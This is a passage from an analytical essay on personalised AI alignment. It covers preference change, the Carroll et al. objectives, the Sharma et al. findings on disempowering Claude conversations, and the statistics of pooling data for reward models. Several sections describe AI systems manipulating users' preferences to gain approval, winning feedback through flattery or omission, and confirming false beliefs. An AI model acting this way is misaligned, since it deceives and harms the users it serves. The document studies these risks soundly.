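A separate argument for the individual does not depend on companies meaning well. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider a market in which every company has its own interest in what users do. A drug maker, for example, might offer doctors a chatbot that favours its products. Each company commits to how its chatbot will behave, and each user then picks the one that serves her best. They ask whether users are better off if companies can treat each of them differently.

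The main condition is that each company's interest splits into separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's interest is roughly a mixture of the companies' interests in her:

$$u_i \approx \sum_j w_{ji}\,F_{ji} + c_i, \qquad w_{ji} \ge 0$$

Here $u_i$ is the benefit to user $i$, $F_{ji}$ is the part of company $j$'s interest that depends on what that user does, $w_{ji}$ is a weight and $c_i$ is a constant. Every company can be biased, as long as some weighted mix of their interests comes close to what the user wants.

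Under this condition, personalisation gives every user nearly as much as a perfectly aligned chatbot could, using only information that the companies share. To see why, suppose a user were doing much worse than this in a stable outcome, where no company can gain by changing its own policy. Any of the companies could offer her the ideal chatbot and win her over without affecting other users. Since the outcome is stable, none of them would gain from doing so. But her interest is a mixture of theirs, so she couldn't gain much either, which contradicts the assumption.

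Without personalisation, the same market can fail completely. In a simplified version of their example, two users both want to know a fact and will do nothing unless they learn it. Company 1 gains 1 point if Ann acts on the fact and 3 points if Ben does nothing. Company 2 gains 1 point if Ben acts on it and 3 if Ann does nothing. If each company must tell both users the same thing, a company that revealed the fact would get 1 point instead of 3, so both companies stay silent. With personalisation, Company 1 tells only Ann and Company 2 tells only Ben. Both users learn the fact, and each company ends up with 1 point instead of 3.

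One policy for everyone can also work, but under stricter conditions. It works, for instance, if each company's interest is a mixture of its users' interests and the company can reveal everything it knows. When Collina and colleagues tested their conditions on survey data, the looser condition fitted better, and the fit improved as they added companies. But they used language models' opinions in place of companies' interests and demographic groups in place of users, so the results give little evidence of what companies gain from advertising or subscriptions.

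The result also assumes that users can tell which chatbot serves them best. Someone who doesn't know that a chatbot left out a warning about carbon monoxide can't take the omission into account when choosing a provider. The result concerns only the users' own benefit, so a market could serve the daughter perfectly and still neglect her father. Finally, it assumes that users lose nothing by switching. A chatbot with two years of information about the daughter has an advantage over a new rival, so personalisation could weaken the competition that is supposed to make it safe.

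## Should the unit be a person's state at one moment?

Even an accurate profile can mislead an assistant, as it did with Cahyono's petrol generator, because people want different things at different times. A system aligned to the moment would answer each request according to what the person wants then, whatever they usually prefer.

### Why the moment matters

Gârbacea argues for the individual as the unit, but some of her evidence suggests a smaller one. Urgency, stress, confidence and the task all affect which answer helps. Someone may welcome speculation while exploring an idea but want certainty before a critical decision. If the daughter's father has just fallen, she needs to know whether to call an ambulance, even if she normally enjoys a long discussion.

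There is also a moral argument for using the person's state at the moment of the request. She has to live with the answer right away, and her calmer self next week can't do that for her. If an assistant refuses what she wants now for the sake of that later self, it acts against the only person present.

Most of the examples, though, show only that an assistant needs information about the moment. Telling the daughter to call an ambulance serves her long-standing aim of keeping her father alive. A lasting preference can also be conditional. Someone who wants breakfast at eight but not at nine, because they have already eaten, has hardly changed their preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and call it debatable whether the preference changes at all.

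The choice of unit matters when a momentary want conflicts with a lasting aim. Suppose the daughter has a bitter phone call with her brother and asks the chatbot to write him a message saying she never wants to see him again. If the standard is what she wants at that moment, the best answer is the most wounding message the chatbot can write. If the standard is what she wants over time, her anger is a reason for the chatbot to ask whether she would rather wait until morning to send it.

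Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, favour the second approach. They argue that people's preferences often derive from their values, and that those values can take priority over an immediate request. They would train a general assistant to meet society's standards for a good assistant, which include letting a person's values change without manipulating them. This sensibly describes what most people want from a human assistant, but someone must be able to tell a passing mood from a real change in values.

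### Different times and different people

The philosopher Derek Parfit questioned whether a person's later preferences should count as much as present ones. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared different times in a life to different people. Many people think it rational to care more about their own interests than about a stranger's, but irrational to care more about today than about next year. Parfit argued that this position is hard to hold, because if it matters whose desire it is, it may also matter when the person has it.

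On this view, aligning a system to one person over a lifetime is a kind of pooling, because the developer has to decide how much weight to give the daughter as she was at 30, as she is now and as she will be at 70. These versions of her may disagree as much as three strangers would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the weights are hard to set, but they also object that treating a person as a collection of moments ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person. For example, when the daughter books a month away for June, she is relying on herself to get on the plane.

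Parfit's comparison shows that a later preference doesn't outrank an earlier one just by being later. It is less convincing as a reason to treat each moment as a separate party, since people who lived that way could hardly keep a promise or finish a degree. It also leaves out the influence a system can have on preferences, which Carroll and colleagues think is crucial for AI. A system that serves someone today can change what that person wants tomorrow, and so change the standard by which people will judge it.

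### A model in which preferences can change

To study this, Carroll and colleagues adapt a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. In the usual version, the system is in some situation $s$, takes an action $a$ and moves to a new situation, and a single fixed reward function scores every step. Their dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state, $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how the person judges the system, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the situation and the person:

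$$(s_{t+1},\,\theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t,\,\theta_t,\,a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, which can score any step, including one taken when the person was in a different state. This lets the model represent someone who now objects to being manipulated later, even if the manipulation would leave them happy. When no course of action is best according to every state the person could reach, the developer has to choose which state's judgment counts.

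In the main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores being left alone at −100 and being shown more conspiracy theories at 100.

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's approval at each step, as he judges it at that step. Influencing him scores −100 at the first step and 100 at every later step, for a total of $100(H-2)$ over $H$ steps. Leaving him alone scores 10 at every step, for a total of $10H$. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores higher, by 20 to 0. Influencing him scores higher over three steps, by 100 to 30, and over ten, by 800 to 100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into someone he did not want to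 become, because he will approve once he has changed.

A defender of this objective could reply that if the new Bob really gains so much, converting him is right. But this assumes that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale and can be added. The natural Bob might also have given a score of −1,000 had he known how many steps were coming. The influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely.

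Carroll and colleagues then change the story but keep the numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, or leave her alone. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would think the trainer should nudge Diana. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule that uses only these numbers can treat them differently.

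### Eight ways to choose whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system. The table shows what each recommends for Bob in his natural state, for Diana when she is tired, and for Derek, a character adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet if he became one.

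| Objective | Judgment that counts | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's judgment at each step | Influence | Nudge | Leave alone |
| Final | The person's judgment at the end | Influence | Nudge | Push |
| Initial | The person's judgment at the start | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push |
| Natural-shift | Judgments the person would have had without the system | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push |
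| Constrained real-time | The judgment at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how judgments develop | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | The current judgment, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push |
| Privileged | One judgment the developer has chosen | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every judgment the person could come to have | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

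The moment can be the unit under either a myopic or a real-time objective. A myopic objective counts only what the person wants now, while a real-time objective counts every moment and judges each by what the person wants at the time. Training a recommendation system to maximise clicks over time resembles the real-time objective, because each click records what the user wanted when clicking.

The final objective reflects the idea that people judge best in hindsight. But it gives no weight to earlier protests, so it rewards influencing Bob even if the system plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles standard training from human feedback, in which annotators judge an answer after reading it. A model can get a high score by persuading them with flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts.

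Aligning a system with a person's initial judgment can lock them into that judgment, even though it seems to remove any reason to influence them. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, and would win him back if he began to have doubts. A therapy chatbot fitted to a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought may still encourage those patterns after the user would otherwise have begun to question them. Retraining the system periodically may not help, because someone who is locked in will express the same preferences again.

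Derek's case shows that the initial objective can also drive a person away from their original outlook. Derek wants to be a poet, so the system pushes him to become one. It then keeps him at it, even though by then he scores every step at −10.

The natural-shift objective avoids some of this by allowing for how a person would have changed anyway. But Derek would have kept his ambition without the system, so under this objective the system still pushes him. The objective also leaves out helping people improve their outlook beyond what they would have managed alone, which is much of a tutor's or therapist's job.

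Constrained real-time goes further and forbids any change in how the person's judgments develop. This protects Bob and Derek but rules out nudging Diana, and in most of the examples it permits only doing nothing.

With a privileged objective, the developer picks one judgment as correct. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an example, and so is any attempt to correct for known biases. A developer could choose the natural Bob and the energetic Diana and get both cases right, but only by knowing in advance which version of each person to choose. A single choice for a general-purpose assistant would have to work for hobbies, politics, diets and divorces that the developer had not considered.

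Carroll and colleagues propose the unambiguously desirable objective themselves. A policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for how the system acts, is acceptable only if every cognitive state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the total score that state $\theta$ would expect to give. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one where switching to another could raise some states' scores only by lowering others'. This permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. It also gives each version a veto, so the tired Diana can block the nudge. *Constructive Alignment* objects that doing nothing always passes the test, so the system would often do nothing. Carroll and colleagues agree that this is the objective's main weakness.

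It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a chatbot. If the daughter asks for advice and gets none, she still has to decide, perhaps after reading the top search results. Her preferences may change as much as if the chatbot had answered.

Toy examples like these show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose judgment counts. The examples give a stronger reason to doubt that a developer could choose a moment and leave the rest to optimisation.

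### Why planning less far ahead is not enough

Influencing Bob benefits the system only from the third step, so one remedy is to stop it from planning that far ahead. A shorter horizon removes some kinds of influence. The system can't learn a strategy that takes longer than its horizon, and it has less incentive to use one whose benefits come slowly.

But a short horizon can also hide the harmful effects of influence, as clickbait shows. Suppose a reader scores an ordinary news story at 5 and a misleading headline at 8, but then trusts the site less and scores everything else on it at 2. A system that looks one step ahead chooses the misleading headline. Over ten steps, that choice totals 26, while ordinary stories total 50. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

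A long horizon brings back Bob's problem. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simplified setting in which a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the original one after leaving it. If the system can get more approval per step on average after the change than it ever could without the change, a real-time objective will favour causing the change once the horizon is long enough, even if the original person would have objected. A developer can therefore choose a horizon that reduces particular risks in a particular product, but no length is safe in general.

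### How often moral judgments change

These examples assume large changes of outlook. Keswani and colleagues measured much smaller changes. When people were asked repeatedly which of two patients should get a kidney, they changed their answer 6 to 20% of the time. The sessions took place over at most two weeks. Each of the six repeated cases appeared twice in every session, so the figure includes changes made within a single session.

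Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain why people changed their answers. People were somewhat less consistent when they took longer to answer, and those who weighed more of the patients' characteristics changed their answers more often.

This instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 147 people who were most consistent, both in their answers and in how they seemed to weigh the patients' characteristics, with the 153 who were least consistent in both. When they trained a separate model on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group. A single model trained on everyone's answers narrowed the gap to 5 points but was less accurate for both groups. For the least consistent people, errors also increased with time since training in three of four tests.

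Some of this loss was unavoidable, because even a perfect model of someone's usual answers is wrong when they answer differently. A developer could reduce the error by predicting each momentary answer, although there is very little data on one person at one moment. The developer would then have to decide whether a change in someone's answers was worth following. Some of the more consistent people relied increasingly on the characteristic they cared about most, perhaps because they were working out what they believed or were getting tired. A developer can't tell which from their choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons.

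The participants were members of the public judging hypothetical patients. Doctors who make such decisions regularly may be more consistent. But people's views may change far more over years than they did in two weeks.

### Approval and regret in real conversations

The best evidence of a conflict between what people want at the time and what they endorse later comes from actual chatbot use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for signs that a conversation could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment.

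Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or the user handed over many personal decisions. Other Claude models rated the conversations, and over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

The most common severe form, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot that had 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software, and advice to a carer is among the riskier subjects.

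Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

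The researchers also looked at a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users' value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, but above average when users had apparently come to believe something false.

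The low ratings are less informative than they seem because the researchers counted expressions of regret among the signs of distorted judgments and actions. The ratings also apply to whole conversations and don't show what the same users would have thought of a different answer. Some people may have good reasons to want someone else to write a difficult message. Still, the Bob example would lead us to expect this pattern. A developer that trained a model to win approval would have little reason to discourage these conversations, and waiting for users' later judgment would not help those who still believed something false.

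Sharma and colleagues tested this further with 360 invented requests designed to invite disempowering answers. For each request, they used a standard preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best of up to 32 candidates. Picking from more candidates barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The preference model therefore wasn't pushing Claude towards such answers, but it did little to prevent them.

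### Can a system serve several timescales?

Gârbacea proposes modeling changing preferences at several timescales. The immediate context would guide the next reply, patterns within a session would reveal temporary goals, and long-term learning would capture a person's stable characteristics. This would help the daughter's chatbot recognize that her anger tonight is unusual and that her loyalty to her brother is not. The developer would still have to decide which timescale should take priority if she insisted on sending the message.

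Reflective preferences are what a person would want after informed and unhurried thought. They seem a natural choice when the momentary want rests on a mistake, as when Yudkowsky's Fred asks for the wrong box. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that other changes in preference don't make a person better informed. A year of caring for her father might leave a daughter more devoted to him, or more determined to have a life of her own. Neither outlook is the informed version of the other, so we can't choose between them by asking what she would want on reflection.

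Reflective preferences are also hard to discover. An assistant would have to infer them from ordinary behaviour, which mixes what people want with the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Separating the two requires further assumptions. Someone who loses at chess, for example, might be a poor player or might be trying to lose. Asking people directly is often better, but their answers still depend on their mood and the wording of the question.

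*Constructive Alignment* proposes governing how a system changes preferences instead of choosing one version of them to satisfy. It divides preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A system would try to improve the person's wellbeing within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it should not set the layers against each other, for example by encouraging someone to earn more for their family through work that keeps them away from it.
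- Reflective endorsement: the person should not look back on the course of events and wish that it had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: the system should not change the person's preferences too much or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make factual errors behind those preferences worse.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

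The third constraint compares the person's expected preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention or, in education, a human tutor. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference at time $t$, the system must satisfy

$$\sum_{t} \Delta_t \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for every } t$$

where $B$ limits the total and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the difference at any one time. This would catch a system that slowly converted Bob. But it counts a lasting change again at every step, so if Diana came to enjoy exercise, that would use up as much of the allowance as an equally large change for the worse. Developers would need some other way to distinguish good changes from bad ones. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges a related difficulty, that limiting change may be wrong where a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

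Reflective endorsement isn't enough to draw the distinction. It relies on the person's judgment at the end of the period, so, like the final objective, it would accept Bob's conversion if he was pleased with it afterwards. Many of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them and might also endorse what had happened. Epistemic integrity gives more protection in such cases, but it covers only matters of fact, not questions like whether the daughter owes her father the month.

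The proposal doesn't specify the limits or how to measure preferences, so nobody can yet test whether a chatbot meets it. Its most practical recommendation is to make requirements stricter as a system's influence grows. A tool that answers one question about train times can safely follow the user's request. But an assistant that the daughter consults every night for two years can change what she wants, so her approval at each moment is weak evidence that it is serving her well.

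## How much data does each unit need?

An assistant that the daughter has consulted every night for two years has hundreds of her requests to learn from, while one she opens for the first time this evening has none. This difference did not arise in the earlier example of a hundred people because the developer was assumed to know everyone's usual answer already.

With real data, the developer faces what statisticians call the bias–variance trade-off. An average over many people hardly changes when the developer asks a different sample, but it may have high bias, meaning that it is far from what any one of them wants. An estimate based on one person's few answers concerns the right person, but it may have high variance, meaning that it could change a good deal if that person answered again. To predict accurately, the developer has to keep the total error from bias and variance small.

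### One person's answers and everyone else's

Suppose a developer wants to know how frank the daughter likes advice to be. People's true scores have a variance of 1 around a population average the developer knows. Each answer she gives equals her true score plus random noise with a variance of 4, from her mood, the wording of the question or a slip.

If the developer ignores her answers and uses the population average, the expected squared error is 1, the variance between people. If it uses only the average of her $n$ answers, the expected squared error is $4/n$. Partial pooling combines the two. With a weight of $w$ on her own answers, the expected squared error is

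$$w^2\,\frac{4}{n} + (1-w)^2$$

This is smallest when $w = n/(n+4)$, where it equals $4/(n+4)$.

| Answers from the daughter | Population average | Her answers alone | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

An estimate from her answers alone beats the population average only once she has given more than four answers. Partial pooling beats both every time. It helps most when the other two estimates are equally bad, and after 20 answers it is only slightly better than using her answers alone.

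The threshold of four is the noise divided by the variance between people, so it differs from one preference to another. If people differed less, with a variance of 0.25, she would have to give more than 16 answers before her own answers were the better guide. A developer can therefore learn someone's preference quickly when people differ widely, but needs a lot of evidence to conclude that someone lacks a preference nearly everyone shares, such as wanting a warning about carbon monoxide.

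*One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on one user's past feedback may exaggerate that user's preferences. In the example, people's estimated scores after one answer each would have a variance of 5, so people would seem more than twice as far apart as they really are.

Partial pooling has the opposite problem, because it makes people seem more alike than they are. It is the best method on average, but it can be less accurate for unusual people. For someone whose true score is two standard deviations from the average, four answers give an expected squared error of 1.25 with partial pooling, but 1 with that person's answers alone.

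The population average takes comparatively little data to learn. If 1,000 randomly chosen people each answer once, the estimate's expected squared error is 0.005. The same number of answers from 50 people, 20 each, gives an error of 0.024, nearly five times as large. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for reward models. With a fixed number of raters, the paper's bound on the error never falls to zero, however many answers each rater gives. For a fixed number of answers, the bound is lowest when every answer comes from a different rater. But a developer that asks each person only once can't tell disagreement between people from noise in their answers.

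### What a group's average is worth

A developer can also pool towards the average of a smaller group. Suppose 20% of the variance between people lies between groups, roughly the share that surveys of cultural values find between countries. If the developer knows the average for the daughter's group, a variance of 0.8 remains, and partial pooling towards that average gives an expected squared error of

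$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{0.8}+\frac{n}{4}} = \frac{4}{n+5}$$

Without knowing her group, the developer would need $n+1$ answers from her to get the same error, so knowing the group is worth one answer. That helps with a new user but makes little difference after 20 answers. With the same amount of noise, a group that accounted for half the variance would be worth four answers. Demographic traits that explained 8% of it, as they did for labels of sexist tweets, would be worth about a third of an answer.

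The developer also has to learn the group's average. If $m$ members answer once each, the expected squared error of their average is $4.8/m$. Using the population average instead gives an error of 0.2, so the group's own answers are more accurate only when more than 24 members respond. With fewer, the developer would do better to assume that the group is like everyone else, which serves a group with unusual norms poorly. This may partly explain why models did worst on CommunityBench's smallest communities.

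Lin and Wei favoured the community partly because one person rarely supplies enough data. Partial pooling weakens that argument because it lets the developer use the community's data to estimate what the daughter wants without adopting the community's average as the standard.

### Predicting a moment that never repeats

A person's state at one moment is harder still to estimate, because it never comes back. Suppose that the noise variance of 4 consists of 1 from real day-to-day changes in what the daughter wants and 3 from error. Even if the developer knew her usual preference exactly, using it to predict what she wants today would leave an expected squared error of 1. One answer from her today would reduce this to 0.75, and three would reduce it to 0.5. Few people would put up with an assistant that asked three questions before every reply.

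The request gives other clues, such as its wording, subject and time of day. To interpret them, the developer needs to know what people wanted on other occasions with similar clues. If the daughter writes that her father has just fallen, the assistant can infer from other people's emergencies that she wants one clear instruction, even if he has never fallen before. If such clues accounted for 60% of the day-to-day variance, the error would drop from 1 to 0.4 without the assistant asking any questions. To serve the moment well, an assistant therefore has to learn from a great many other moments, most of them in other people's lives.

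There is some evidence that adapting to the request helps. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of prompting a model to predict which answers a user had preferred. The model either used a fixed profile of the user or wrote a new profile and list of criteria for each request. On data from PRISM, OpenAI's o3 was correct 63.9% of the time with new profiles and 58.5% with fixed ones. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, the figures were 69.1% and 67.7%, a difference within the margin of error.

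The two methods differed in other ways, so adapting to the request may not explain the whole gain. One user's profiles changed only moderately between requests. The model gave helpfulness 30% of the weight for both a music recommendation and a question about moral responsibility, while accuracy rose from 20% for the first to 25% for the second.

### A few shared reward functions

Frankness is a single score, but a reward model has to judge any answer to any request. One person could never supply enough choices to train such a model from scratch. Reward factorisation gets round this by assuming that people care about the same few qualities and differ mainly in how much weight they give each one. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version PReF. It adds up weighted qualities in the same way as the scores that Guan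 and colleagues described, except that the developer doesn't name the qualities in advance. Instead, PReF learns a set of base reward functions, which all users share, and each user's weights for them. It does this in four steps:

1. Many users judge the same pairs of answers, which gives a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair.
2. An algorithm looks for a few patterns that reproduce the table when mixed in different proportions, and a neural network learns to score new answers on each pattern.
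3. A new user compares some pairs. The system keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only this user's weights, choosing each pair to reduce its uncertainty about them.
4. The system uses the weighted score to steer a language model's answers, without retraining the model.

Shenfeld and colleagues later had GPT-4 describe the patterns, and its labels included "informal vs. formal". PReF is a form of partial pooling because it learns the base functions from everyone and the weights from one person. When that person has answered few questions, PReF also pulls the weights towards zero, which represents indifference rather than the average user's preferences.

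Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a pooled reward model and with a separate model for each user. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF's score for telling preferred responses from rejected ones was 10–15% higher than the pooled model's. The separate models did badly and needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF. Using more than six base functions helped little, at least with 40 answers per user. Fifteen carefully chosen questions were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

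Most of these users were simulated. In one dataset, a language model played 84 users who each had two traits from a short list, so the population fitted the method's main assumption by design. The researchers also tested 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons to set their weights and 15 more as a test. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. That is impressive for 15 comparisons. But the volunteers may have shared some tastes, such as a preference for longer answers, and a single adjustment fitted to everyone's data would have served those just as well.

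Barreto and colleagues independently proposed the same design and tested it on simulated users who liked or disliked 13 features of an answer, such as length or number of adverbs. With ten examples from a new user, the design predicted that user's choices about 70% of the time. Its advantage over a pooled model grew with the number of raters and how much they disagreed. If users agree, a pooled model may need less data.

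They also tried learning the features from pooled data, without recording who had made each choice, and then fitting weights for each user. This did no better than the pooled model. A developer that doesn't keep at least a code number for the annotator behind each comparison may therefore be unable to personalise well later, however many comparisons it has kept.

Users can share a starting point for training instead of a set of reward functions. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) grouped users whose training updates were compatible, trained a common starting model for each group and then adapted it to each user. In an early test with 15 users and 20 examples each, this method scored 0.820 on a combined measure of helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, compared with 0.728 for training on each user's examples alone.

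### How many choices, and how many clusters?

P-GenRM is a reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained to write a profile of the user and a set of criteria before scoring an answer. On the Chatbot Arena data, its accuracy depended heavily on how many of the user's past choices it had.

| Past choices per user | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

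A pooled reward model built on the same base model was right 67.2% of the time. A developer with only one or two of a user's past choices would have done better to treat that user as average, much as in the frankness example. The exact threshold is uncertain, because each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. On PRISM, three past choices gave P-GenRM a lead of only 2 points over the pooled model. Both datasets were also filtered to keep cases where personalisation should matter, so the gains in ordinary use are probably smaller.

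P-GenRM can also sort people into clusters, which Zhang and colleagues call prototypes, and combine scores based on the user's own choices with scores based on the choices of the most similar people. Accuracy was 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM without prototypes, 74.3% and 67.5% with 50, and 73.5% and 67.2% with 125.

Part of the gain came from scoring each answer several times. Repeated scoring with only the user's own choices gave 73.6% and 65.8%, so data from similar users added only 0.7 and 1.7 points. The number of similar users the system used also affected the results.

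| Scores based on the user's own choices | Scores based on similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Going from 8 similar users to 16 in P-GenRM brings in people who are less like the user, and this lowered performance on PRISM by more than 3 points. It doesn't give other people more weight, because P-GenRM averages the two sets of scores separately before adding them. A cluster can add to what a developer knows about someone, but relying on similar users alone did much worse in this test than relying on the user's own choices.

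In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) tested the number of clusters more directly. They trained a model on MovieLens, a dataset of about a million film ratings from 6,040 people, to predict which of several films a person watched next. They grouped the people into clusters by age, gender and occupation. Ordinary training compares the rewards for different answers to the same request, whereas their method compares each reward with the usual reward for the person's cluster, so that people who are hard to please don't lose influence on the model.

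| Clusters | Correct predictions | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.2% | 8.5 points |
| 10 | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| 15 | 75.2% | 10.2 points |
| 20 | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
| 25 | 76.1% | 9.4 points |
| 30 | 74.7% | 16.9 points |
| 50 | 74.1% | 26.9 points |

Accuracy was 73.0% with a single cluster. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first five clusters, and accuracy barely changed between 5 and 25. The gap was smallest at 20 clusters, which was also the best number by a separate statistical test of the clusters. But the gap was several points larger at both 15 and 25, so the small gap at 20 may be partly due to chance.

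Wang and colleagues attribute the wide gaps at 30 and 50 clusters to clusters with too little data. Chance may also widen them, since the best and worst of many small groups usually look further apart than those of a few large ones. How people were grouped clearly mattered, because assigning them to clusters at random removed nearly all the gain over ordinary training. But the test was about films, and there is no reason to expect 20 clusters to be the right number for moral or political questions.

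### When a pooled model does as well

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports the least favourable evidence for personal reward models. On PRISM, a pooled reward model predicted 77.9% of new users' choices, while seven personalised methods predicted between 52.8% and 74.3%. The margin of error for the best of these, PReF, overlapped with the pooled model's. Zhang and colleagues found much the same for older methods, three of which scored 57–58% on Chatbot Arena, compared with 67.2% for the pooled model.

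PReF had beaten a pooled model in its developers' own test on PRISM, and the difference is probably due to the data. PReF needs many people to judge the same answers, but PRISM's participants wrote their own requests, so their judgments hardly overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues filled the gaps with simulated judgments until each request had 50. Real data of the kind PReF needs are scarce, though the Community Alignment dataset comes closer.

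Personalisation did better in Rezk and colleagues' test on summaries, where users had simple preferences about style and had each made about 100 choices. The two best personalised methods scored 87.0% and 82.6%, while the pooled model scored 73.7%. This roughly fits the arithmetic, since there was more data on each person and less to learn. How a developer builds the pooled model also matters. A second version, which averaged its scores over all the words in an answer, reached only 62.1% on PRISM.

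Their more serious criticism is that a reward model can predict people's choices well without helping a language model write what they want. They used each reward model to guide a language model word by word, adding the reward to the language model's estimate of how likely each word was. One method's reward model by itself predicted 77.8% of users' choices between summaries, but the combined system ranked the same pairs correctly only about 53% of the time. On another dataset, where the task was to write titles for abstracts in each researcher's own style, methods whose accuracy differed by 20 points produced almost equally good titles.

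Putting examples of the user's past choices in the prompt worked better than any of the reward models if the language model had at least 3 billion parameters. Barreto and colleagues found the opposite, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro doing no better than chance after ten examples. Their simulated users chose based on features like the number of adverbs, which are hard to infer from examples and probably unlike most people's reasons. For a developer with a capable model and a few of someone's past choices, putting those choices in the prompt seems like the sensible place to start.

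A larger model doesn't make up for having little data about the user. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% accuracy in each of the three subject areas. A 7-billion-parameter model beat a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family in all of them.

### How different do the users have to be?

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when factorised rewards are learnable, partly to explain these mixed results. Kang's answer is that the users' weights must together cover every direction in which a change to the shared reward functions could change someone's best answer. Otherwise the system could have a function wrong and no user's choices would reveal it.

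Suppose answers vary in detail and warmth, and everyone gives the two equal weight. If the system scores an answer one point too high for detail and one point too low for warmth, the errors cancel for every user, so the system can't learn to correct them from anyone's choices. The errors would matter for a new user who wanted detail without warmth.

A simpler test, which is sufficient but not always necessary, uses the average of each user's list of weights, $\lambda_i$, multiplied by itself:

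$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_i \lambda_i^{\top}\big]$$

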